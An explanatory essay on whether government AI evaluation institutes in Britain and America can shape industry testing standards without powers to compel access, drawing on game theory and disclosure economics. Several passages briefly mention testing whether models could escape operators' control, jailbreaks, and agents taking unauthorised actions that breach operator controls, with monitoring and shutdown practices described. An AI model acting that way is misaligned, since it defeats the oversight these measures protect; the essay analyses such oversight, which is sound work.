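# Can government AI evaluation institutes set standards without the power to compel testing?

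## What the institutes do and what they cannot compel

An AI evaluation institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, mostly large general-purpose ones like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and studies how to test them. Typical tests measure whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, how well its safeguards resist attempts to break them, and whether it could escape its operators' control. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Araujo, Fort and Guest counted seven jurisdictions with such a body by October 2024. They grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" because all three were technical bodies inside government, dealt only with the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers.

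An institute without regulatory powers cannot order a company to submit a model, change it or hold back its release, but governments expect the institutes to shape how the industry tests and manages its products. Whether they can is still disputed, and much of the dispute is about what the institutes are allowed to do.

### Origins, names and missions

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 with £100 million to spend. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Ministers gave their reasons in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The release of ChatGPT had taken them by surprise. The companies that built the most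 advanced systems did most of the testing themselves, no outsider could verify the results, and developers' safety research had "no common standard in quality or consistency". Some tests also require secret knowledge about weapons and security that only governments hold.

In the same paper, the department said the institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe or bear responsibility for release decisions. Its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests. Access depended on a pledge by the leading companies to give the taskforce priority access to their systems. The department hoped they would do the same for the institute, the taskforce's successor.

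In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the UK government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The 2023 plan was wider, and its priorities included biased outputs and effects on democracy. In a July 2026 reorganisation, the prime minister moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). The institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

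No statute gives the institute powers over developers. An earlier government plan would have put it on a statutory footing, but the aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still found no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

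The American institute has been less stable. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, and within days his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute. The administration put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department that writes mostly voluntary standards and guidelines. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but the institute survived. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence" across the federal government.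 Dinner (2026) covered the order from inside NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's present duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, assessing foreign models for hidden backdoors and helping industry write voluntary standards. The centre is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to work for American dominance of international standards. A foreign government would have reason to consider these commercial and diplomatic aims when deciding whose tests to adopt.

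The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had no permanent head in November 2026. Two former officials told the news agency anonymously that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, but others think closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money.

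### Four powers over a product

In American car safety, one agency does nearly everything. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Such arrangements involve four powers: to obtain a product for testing, to choose the test, to publish the result and to restrict the product's sale or use. In AI, different bodies hold some of these powers, and nobody holds the rest.

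AI models can be harder to obtain for testing than cars, which an agency can buy. An unreleased model sits on its developer's servers, and outsiders can examine it only if the developer grants access before release. The UK institute gets this access through voluntary agreements, which do not guarantee it. In September 2026 the institute wrote that, by Anthropic's account, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. By October a minister could confirm that testing of the latest generation of models was under way, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Open-weight models are an exception because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run them. CAISI could therefore assess GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, without the company's consent.

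A developer that grants access might still try to decide what an institute examines, so choosing the tests is itself a power. The UK institute set its own priorities in 2023: help with misuse, harm to society, the strength of safeguards and loss of control. The American centre has less freedom to choose. In Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, President Trump had the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, lead the work on a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not include NIST in its list of agencies responsible for that benchmark. NIST is instead involved in a separate voluntary scheme for companies to disclose their models.

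Unpublished test results can inform ministers, but nobody else can use them as a reference point. The UK institute published an evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos model within a week of the company's decision in spring 2026 to withhold the model from general release. The American centre, by contrast, had stopped publishing its safety reports, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why. The White House completed the wider federal testing framework that month but had not released it when reporters asked in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

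Neither the British nor the American institute can restrict the sale or use of a model. The US government can. In June 2026 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that the letter cited export-control law. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The company believed that officials had acted on a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon had found weaknesses in the model, and that Amazon had been in contact with the government before the order. On that account, at least some of the evidence for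 the most drastic intervention in an AI product so far came from a private company. Trump's executive order, signed ten days earlier, disclaims any mandatory licensing of models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's later steps nonetheless amount to a licensing system.

The table's entries for Japan and Singapore rest on the survey by Araujo and colleagues, so they describe the position in October 2024. At that time, Japan's institute ran evaluations and developed standards but had no regulatory powers. Singapore had given the role to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, and the researchers found too little information to classify it. The EU AI Office, by contrast, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model, have it restricted or withdrawn,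 and impose fines for refusal.

| Body | Obtain a model | Choose the test | Publish the result | Restrict sale or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute (AISI) | By agreement | Yes, for models it receives | Yes, in practice | No |
| US centre (CAISSI) | By agreement | Yes, for unclassified tests | Yes, but had stopped by August 2026 | No |
| Japan's institute | No power to compel | Designs tests, cannot impose them | No power over developers' objections | No |
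| Singapore's institute | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | Yes, by law | Yes | Within confidentiality rules | Yes, by law |

For closed models, "by agreement" in the first column limits the entries in the columns to its right. The UK institute can design any test it likes and write up its findings, but only for models that somebody has given it access to.

### Three things called standards

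A standard, in the broad sense, is a published and repeatable rule for measuring something, managing it or judging it acceptable. An institute may be well placed to set one kind but not another.

A test method specifies how to measure something, so that two laboratories examining the same model should get comparable results. It leaves open what result is good enough. One example is Inspect, open-source software for running evaluations, which the UK institute released so that other researchers can use and build on it.

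Rules for managing risk concern how an organisation behaves. On 16 October 2026 CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. The practices, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, cover cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's controls. Under the practices, a company should give each agent only the access its task requires, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, set up decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds, and prepare a shutdown policy. It should restart work only when senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, and the practices leave it to those leaders to decide what level is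 acceptable.

A threshold sets which result is acceptable, or what must happen once a model reaches a certain result. Under the classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409, a model whose cyber abilities exceed a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". If its developer has chosen to take part, the government then asks for up to 30 days with the model before other trusted partners receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets this threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The threshold is also secret, so it is not a standard in the ordinary sense, which requires publication. The public cannot tell whether it is set at a sensible level or whether officials apply it in the same way to every company.

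The UK institute deliberately designed its evaluations without a pass or fail result, so they set no thresholds. The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee think a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts, and that the institute should supply the evidence. This seems right for thresholds but much less obviously right for test methods. How to measure a model's hacking skill is mainly a technical question, but how much of that skill the public should tolerate in a product on open sale is a political one, however good the measurements are.

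Formal standards usually come from organizations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), rather than from ministers or laboratories. Both are associations of national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. Committees of experts, many of them employed by the companies concerned, draft and debate the text, and the national bodies vote on it. The process commonly takes about three years. The resulting standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it, but it carries weight because it has wide agreement, including from many of the firms it affects.

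An evaluation institute is a single government laboratory with its own staff and, in some cases, access to secret intelligence. Unlike ISO, it examines products itself, and it can publish a method as soon as it is ready, without waiting for a vote. That speed is valuable because developers release important models every few months, but it also means that nobody outside the institute has agreed to the method. NIST has tried to join the two systems. A task group in its AI consortium, which brought together more than 280 organisations when NIST founded it in 2023, writes "zero drafts" of testing standards and submits them to the private-sector standards process, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. The standards committees then decide what to do with the drafts.

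### Two opposed theses

On one view, an institute's lack of legal powers matters less than it seems. If the institute tests well and publishes its methods, others can use methods they would struggle to develop themselves. Companies adopt them voluntarily because they are good. Laws, purchasing contracts or companies' own safety policies then cite them as a standard, which gives the standard a force the institute could not give it and makes it the norm.

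Marta Granados Hernández makes this kind of case for the UK institute in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis. The institute recruited from the leading laboratories, which helped it win the companies' trust, and it publishes its methods. She writes that it found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. She concedes that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told her he doubted that any single evaluator could set global standards. Granados Hernández held a fellowship funded by Google, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. That is no reason to dismiss her argument, but she is writing as an outsider about a relationship that both sides benefit from presenting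 as productive.

The opposing view is that a test does not govern developers who are free to refuse it. The MPs argue that companies which cooperate only by choice may keep a new model back until it is on sale, stay silent about incidents, or do nothing when a public body judges a model differently from its developer. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* made a similar criticism in 2024, when the UK institute was about six months old, and called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. American government researchers have identified the same weakness in the 30-day review, which leaves a gap whenever a major developer declines to take part. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reported that the evidence also showed companies applying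 different safety thresholds and judging for themselves whether their systems meet them.

Both sides can accept the GPT-5 episode, so it does not settle the matter. A company that repairs a flaw before launch may be deferring to the institute, or it may be glad of free expert help with a problem it wanted to solve anyway. A better test would be a case in which the company could have kept quiet about a finding, and acting on it meant a late launch or a weaker product. Sceptics need to show that companies ignore the institutes in such cases. They also have to explain how a regulator with full legal powers but no skill at testing would know what to demand. Their opponents have to acknowledge that when a law cites a voluntary standard, legislators are compelling the developer, and that the institute has influence only for as long as legislators, buyers or judges choose to back it. An institute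 might reasonably accept that arrangement, but it would then matter a great deal why a company should follow a standard before any of them has backed it.

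## Why a company might follow a standard that nobody enforces

A company may follow an unenforced standard because it would be worse off if it didn't. Other standards impose a burden that rivals can avoid, so a company needs another reason to comply. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can illustrate the difference with two developers and a few invented payoffs.

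### Two games between two developers

Suppose two AI developers must each choose between two formats for reporting their safety tests, and customers can compare the results only if the formats match. Each developer gets 3, in arbitrary units, if they choose the same format and 0 if they don't. Once both use the same format, neither will switch alone, since it would fall from 3 to 0. Their only problem is choosing the same one. If each tosses a coin, they match half the time and get 1.5 each on average.

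An institute can solve this problem by publishing format X as its standard. Even a developer that sees only a 60% chance of its rival following the standard can expect a payoff of 1.8 from using X and 1.2 from using Y, so it uses X, and the rival reasons the same way. This still works when the developers disagree about which format is better. If X resembles one company's in-house system, that company might get 4 from it and the other only 2. The other would have preferred Y, but 2 is better than the 0 it would get if the two used different formats. Companies therefore have reason to argue over such a standard while a committee is drafting it, but to comply once it is published.

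Now suppose the developers agree on the format, but the test is expensive and delays a release. If both test, each gets 3. If only one tests, the one that skips reaches the market first and gets 4, while the tester gets 1. If both skip, each gets 2.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A skips | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by skipping the test. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests, and 2 instead of 1 if B skips. B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 2, when they could have had 3 by both testing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and publishing an excellent test doesn't change it. A penalty for skipping does, if the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it is above 1. With a certain penalty of 1.5, A would get only 2.5 from skipping if B tests and 0.5 if B skips, so testing would be better in both cases. A fine of 5 that catches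 one skipper in ten has an expected value of only 0.5, so A would still do better by skipping.

The penalty could be a lost contract or a damaged reputation rather than a punishment from the state, and a reward for testing would also work. If an institute's specialists give every developer that submits a model free help worth 1.5, testing becomes the better choice by 0.5. OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5 can be read as an example of a developer benefiting from such help. Repetition can also encourage testing, because two developers that face the same choice with every new model can each threaten to stop testing for good once the other skips. A developer that skips then gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so skipping brings no net gain as long as the developer values each round at least half as much as the one before. But the threat works only if each company can find out whether the other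 has tested, and it fails if a single release could win the whole market.

Definitions of terms, test log formats, shared software such as Inspect and common ways of describing an incident all resemble the format game. Giving an institute several weeks with a model before release, paying for stronger safeguards and holding back a model after a bad result resemble the testing game. Some documents contain both kinds of rule. One of the ten practices that CAISSI and its partner agencies issued for AI agents is a monitored gateway, which a company might well install without being asked because it protects the company's own network. Another is to stop work until senior leaders are satisfied, which causes a delay that a rival can use.

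### When silence gives a company away

Buyers could penalize a company that stays silent about its test results by valuing its product less. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, worked out when this would happen by imagining a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say as little as he likes. Buyers who see no label conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". They take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. This holds even though Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never see his customers again, and so has the strongest motive to mislead them.

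Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

Five developers whose models have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 can illustrate this process, which economists call "unravelling". Buyers in this example are less suspicious than Grossman's. They assume that a silent developer's model has the average score of all the silent developers' models, and they pay a price equal to that average. At first everyone is silent and every model sells for 60. The developer at 100 publishes its score and gains 40. The other four now average 50, so the developer at 80 publishes and gains 30. The remaining three average 40, so the developer at 60 publishes.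 The last two average 30, so the developer at 40 publishes too. Only the developer at 20 is left, and buyers can work out its score without an announcement.

| Developer's score | Price if it stays silent with those below it | Gain from publishing, before costs | If publishing is free | If publishing costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | Publishes | Publishes |
| 80 | 50 | 30 | Publishes | Publishes |
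| 60 | 40 | 20 | Publishes | Publishes |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | Publishes | Silent |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | Indifferent | Silent |

If testing and publishing cost 15, the top three developers still publish, because each gains at least 20 by doing so. The developer whose model is worth 40 would be left with 25 after costs, less than the 30 it gets by staying silent alongside the developer whose model is worth 20. That weakest developer would keep only 5 by publishing, so it also stays silent and sells for 10 more than its model is worth. Grossman and Oliver Hart proved the general result in 1980, and Boyan Jovanovic in 1982, that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose, according to the literature review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010).

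An institute can lower the threshold by making tests cheaper. If a test cost less than 10, the developer at 40 would publish too. Forcing disclosure is harder to justify in this model, because a law that made the two silent developers publish would cost them 30 in total and leave their combined revenue at 60. Jovanovic concluded that compulsory disclosure is excessive when cost is the only obstacle. But his argument, like the five-developer example, assumes that the harm from a bad product falls on the buyer, who can pay less for it. Someone who buys an AI model to write software may not care that a stranger could use the same model to plan an attack, and would then pay nothing extra for a model that prevents this.

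That is one of several assumptions the theory needs. Dranove and Jin list eight, including that sellers know their own quality, that quality runs along a single scale and that disclosure costs nothing. AI safety doesn't fit a single scale well, because a model may resist misuse by would-be bomb-makers and still be dangerous in the hands of a hacker. Outsiders must also be able to check the claims. In Grossman's example, patients can't verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody has defined "best". An institute without any powers can contribute a good deal here by publishing a test method that gives such claims a definite meaning.

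Even truthful, checkable claims can mislead if a company chooses which ones to make. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data, say five results out of fifty, so the salesman reports the five most favourable. Buyers who understand this will discount the claims, but they still learn less than they would from all fifty. An institute that fixes in advance which tests developers should report removes that choice, at least for those that follow the standard.

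Buyers must also know which developers have refused. Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, but confidential testing removes this knowledge. If an institute gives its results only to the developer and to ministers, buyers cannot tell whether a model did well, did badly or was never tested. In the example, all five models go back to selling for 60, and the developer at 100 earns nothing extra for its safety.

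A company may be free to announce a confidential result itself, but this restores only part of the pressure. *Certification Design with Common Values* credits Ronald Dye with showing in 1985 that when some sellers do not know their own quality, low-quality sellers can hide among them. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, describe the same effect with tests that are sometimes inconclusive. Suppose publishing is free and a test of any of the five developers has an even chance of producing no clear result. A silent developer may then have scored badly or have nothing to report, and buyers will put its score at about 51, the average over both possibilities. The developers at 20 and 40 therefore stay silent. An institute could prevent this by announcing which developers it has tested and which have refused, without revealing any scores, but it would risk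 offending companies whose goodwill it needs for access.

Companies in real markets disclose less than the theory predicts. Before American law required nutrition labels, many makers of fattier salad dressings did not print the fat content. Alan Mathios found that sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once labels became mandatory, so shoppers had not been assuming that a missing figure meant a high one. Only about half of health maintenance organisations, American insurers that also arrange their members' care, disclosed their quality through a national certifying committee. Some reported their data to the committee but told it not to publish the data under their names, so cost cannot explain why they stayed silent. According to Dranove and Jin, the insurers that allowed publication scored better on average, but the two groups' scores overlapped, so refusing to publish was only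 weak evidence that a particular insurer was worse.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people receiving information depart from the theory more than those disclosing it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player held private information and decided whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, much as the theory predicts, but the other players were often not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback about their mistakes. Buyers of AI systems will get little such feedback on the gravest risks, because catastrophes are rare. Government departments and large companies with specialist staff may be better than the public at interpreting silence.

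Companies can also have commercial reasons to keep good results private. Hotz and Xiao show that when products differ in several ways, better information can make customers more willing to switch, which sets off a price war and lowers every firm's profits. Even the maker of the better product may then prefer not to disclose its results.

### Regulation by information

In the early 1990s the European Community created a group of agencies for areas such as the environment, medicines, workplace safety and drug addiction. Most of them could do little beyond collecting and publishing information. The European Environment Agency, for instance, gathers data from national bodies and encourages them to measure pollution in the same way, but it cannot punish polluters. Majone (1997), in *The New European Agencies*, argued that these limited powers, which most observers took as a sign of weakness, could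 be an opportunity.

Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist, starts from the idea that information changes people's expectations and therefore their behavior. An agency can influence an industry by providing information instead of giving orders, and Majone thought that such methods often work better than direct regulation. But people respond only to information they believe, so the agency depends on its reputation. International networks can protect that reputation. An official who changes a finding to please a minister loses standing with foreign colleagues and will find it harder to work with them later, so the official has a reason to resist the minister. On this view, CAISI staff under pressure to soften a finding would have to consider how their British and Japanese counterparts would judge it.

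Some of the evidence is encouraging. After Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, according to a study by Jin and Phillip Leslie. In Massachusetts, larger water utilities that had to post quality reports to their customers cut their total violations by 30–44%. But in both cases the law forced the subjects to disclose, and health inspectors can walk into a restaurant kitchen without asking. They show that information can do much of a regulator's work once somebody has the power to collect it. India's Green Rating Project is closer to the position of an AI institute, because a campaigning organisation without legal powers ran it. The project rated the country's largest pulp and paper plants, and Dranove and Jin report that it led to significant reductions in pollution at dirty plants, though not at cleaner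 ones. A paper mill's discharge into a river is, however, easier for outsiders to observe than the abilities of an unreleased model. (Crash-test ratings for cars, another favourable case, have the same advantage.)

Influence from industry can damage an institute's credibility, as influence from government can. A company that issues bonds chooses and pays the agency that rates them, which gives the agency a motive to be generous. AI institutes do not charge developers for evaluations, but they need access to models, which developers can withhold. A developer that dislikes one institute's methods might offer early access to a more lenient institute abroad. A seal of approval can also attract untrustworthy companies if nobody checks them properly. Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

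Kelemen (2002), in *The Politics of ‘Eurocratic’ Structure and the New European Agencies*, gives a less hopeful explanation for the European agencies' weakness. The European Commission, the Community's executive, wanted more capacity to regulate, but member states would not give it more staff or authority. They accepted separate agencies instead, limited their powers and put national appointees on their management boards. Kelemen draws on American research according to which opponents of regulation, when they get a say in an agency's design, give it vague duties and a fragmented structure, so that it may in part be "designed to fail".

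How an agency came to be weak does not settle what it can achieve, and Majone knew that governments had denied these agencies their powers. The history is more damaging to his condition that an agency be independent. Governments that refuse an agency powers because they want to keep control are unlikely to leave its findings alone. Geradin (2004), in *The Development of European Regulatory Agencies*, also found the agencies useful but hampered, partly because European law restricted how much authority the Commission could delegate to them. Even the European medicines agency, which came closest to being a full regulator, gave scientific opinions on which the Commission took the legal decision. Companies had a strong reason to respect those opinions, because they needed the Commission's approval to market a drug across the Community. (A British committee on drug safety in the 1960s had to manage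 without such a law.)

### The threat of a law

A company may follow a voluntary standard to avoid a compulsory one if it believes the government will otherwise legislate. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy", a phrase associated with Fritz Scharpf, who studied how negotiators behave when they know the state can impose a result if they fail to agree.

The testing game shows how strong the threat has to be. Suppose that a law would lower each developer's payoff by 4, and that the government threatens to pass it if either developer skips the test. Both developers think there is a 30% chance that the government will follow through, so a skipped test lowers each one's expected payoff by 1.2. If B tests, A now gets 3 by testing and an expected 2.8 by skipping, so it tests. If the chance of a law were below 25%, the expected loss would be less than the 1 that A gains by skipping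 when there is no threat, and A would skip.

But a threat against the whole industry would also harm companies that comply. If A expects B to skip, the law is just as likely whatever A does, so A does better by skipping, which gives it 0.8, than by testing, which gives it −0.2. With these numbers, A will test only if it is more than 83% sure that B will too. The threat makes the testing game more like the format game, because each developer now needs to know what the other is doing. An institute that could confirm which companies had tested would then be valuable, even if somebody else had made the threat. A penalty above 1 that fell only on the company that skipped would work without such assurances.

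Two studies of the chemical industry suggest that companies do more voluntarily when they face a threat of regulation or punishment. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), compared releases of toxic chemicals across American states, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was. Companies cut their releases more in states where regulation was more likely by this measure. The measure is imperfect, since a state with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code of conduct, adopted after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. At the time, the code had no outside inspection and no real punishment for members that ignored it. Members improved their environmental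 performance more slowly than companies that had not joined.

A company that wants to prevent a law has reason to do just enough to make legislators lose interest, which may be much less than the law would have required. The threat of a law also has to be believable. Dranove and Jin cite James Q. Wilson's argument that disclosure laws are hard to pass because their benefits are spread over millions of consumers, while their costs fall on a few sellers, who have a strong reason to lobby against them. Such laws have often followed a scandal, as American food law followed *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel about the meat-packing industry. An institute cannot create this threat itself. It has to rely on ministers and legislators, whose hints at an AI law become less believable each time no bill appears.

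A threat of compulsory disclosure can also backfire. Several economists have shown that when information is costly to obtain, a duty to reveal it may lead companies to collect less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever it found. An AI developer that expected to have to publish every dangerous ability it discovered could likewise run fewer tests, unless the law also required specific ones.

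## How institutes obtain models by agreement

The British and American institutes have obtained dozens of models by agreement with the developers. But in September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to hold new models back from the British institute, which had no legal means of getting them.

### From agreement to report

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Officials did not say how long the agreements last, how early a company must hand over a model or what happens if it withdraws.

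Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards, because the ordinary version refuses dangerous requests and its refusals conceal what it can do. Suppose a model answers 3 out of 100 questions about growing a pathogen with its safeguards on, and 70 with them off. The first score measures the safeguards, and the second is roughly what an attacker would gain by defeating them. An institute needs both versions to get both scores, and only the developer of a closed model can supply the version without safeguards.

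How evaluators access a model also affects security. If the developer gives them a copy of the parameters, a thief could steal it from the government. If they connect to the company's servers instead, the company could see their questions, some of which draw on secret knowledge about weapons. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, which would protect the questions, but NIST did not say whether such testing requires a company to hand over a copy of its model.

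The executive order of June 2026 that set up a separate federal scheme for early access also outlines how the US government would protect companies' secrets. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, leaks or theft by insiders, how officials may use a model, and disclosure to others, but does not specify what those requirements are. It also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court, so a company that wanted a binding promise of secrecy would need a contract.

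A developer has to trust more people than the small staff of CAISI, the testing centre. Evaluators from across the US government can take part in CAISI's tests, and specialists from several agencies regularly give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

Officials have said little publicly about how long tests take. The UK institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But a minister in the House of Lords said that the institute had Mythos before its release, so testing may have taken longer than six days. A short window favours tests that an institute has already built, because evaluators have little time to design new ones for unexpected abilities.

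The institute then tells the developer what it found. The UK institute also suggests fixes, and Narayan told Parliament that its findings lead to "tangible changes" before deployment. The developer may make all, some or none of the changes before releasing the model.

TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported the evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said that if the UK institute or an intelligence agency gave a serious warning, the company could stop training a model, halt its deployment or decide not to release it. Lord Booth Smith, for Anthropic, said the company would withdraw a model if one of these bodies produced convincing evidence that it was unsafe. These assurances do not oblige either company to accept the institute's view of the evidence. Both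 men also pointed out that a developer cannot always switch off a model that another firm hosts.

### The record since 2023

The leading companies promised the UK taskforce priority access in 2023, and the Bletchley summit that November produced an agreement on testing before release. Within seven months, MPs complained that some developers had not kept to the agreement. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found the institute could not get certain models and asked the next government to name any company that had refused access. Research Professional News reported in May 2024 that the committee praised the institute's staff but called the lack of access a "major concern".

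Ministers remained reluctant to name companies. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on which models it tests or can obtain, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Officials have been more willing to name models when the news is good. In September 2026, under criticism for missing an Anthropic model, the Cabinet Office said that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Naming models selectively protects companies that refuse access, because buyers who do not know about a refusal cannot penalise it.

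In the United States, the Biden administration made the first agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. These agreements allowed limited safety testing, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. The May 2026 agreements extended testing to three more companies. NIST said it had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the arrangement and called CAISI the right place in government for this work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

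By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and the UK institute had tested over 30 models. These totals are not directly comparable, because one model can be evaluated several times and CAISI's figure seems to include assessments made after release. A count of the models each institute missed would be more useful, but neither total comes with one. If the UK institute tested 30 important releases, for example, that would be nearly all of them if there were 35, but less than a third if there were 100.

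There is better evidence that the institutes can obtain some of the strongest models. The Star reported that the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing in spring 2026. In June the Lords minister described the institute as one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The agreement was useful because it gave the institute a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, rather than only outdated or harmless ones.

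### The order of June 2026

In early May, NIST presented CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created another route to early access and put the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of it. They consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal story covered in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

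Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model" on the classified cyber benchmark. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. One purpose is to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, presumably by letting its operators find weaknesses before attackers can use a similar model.

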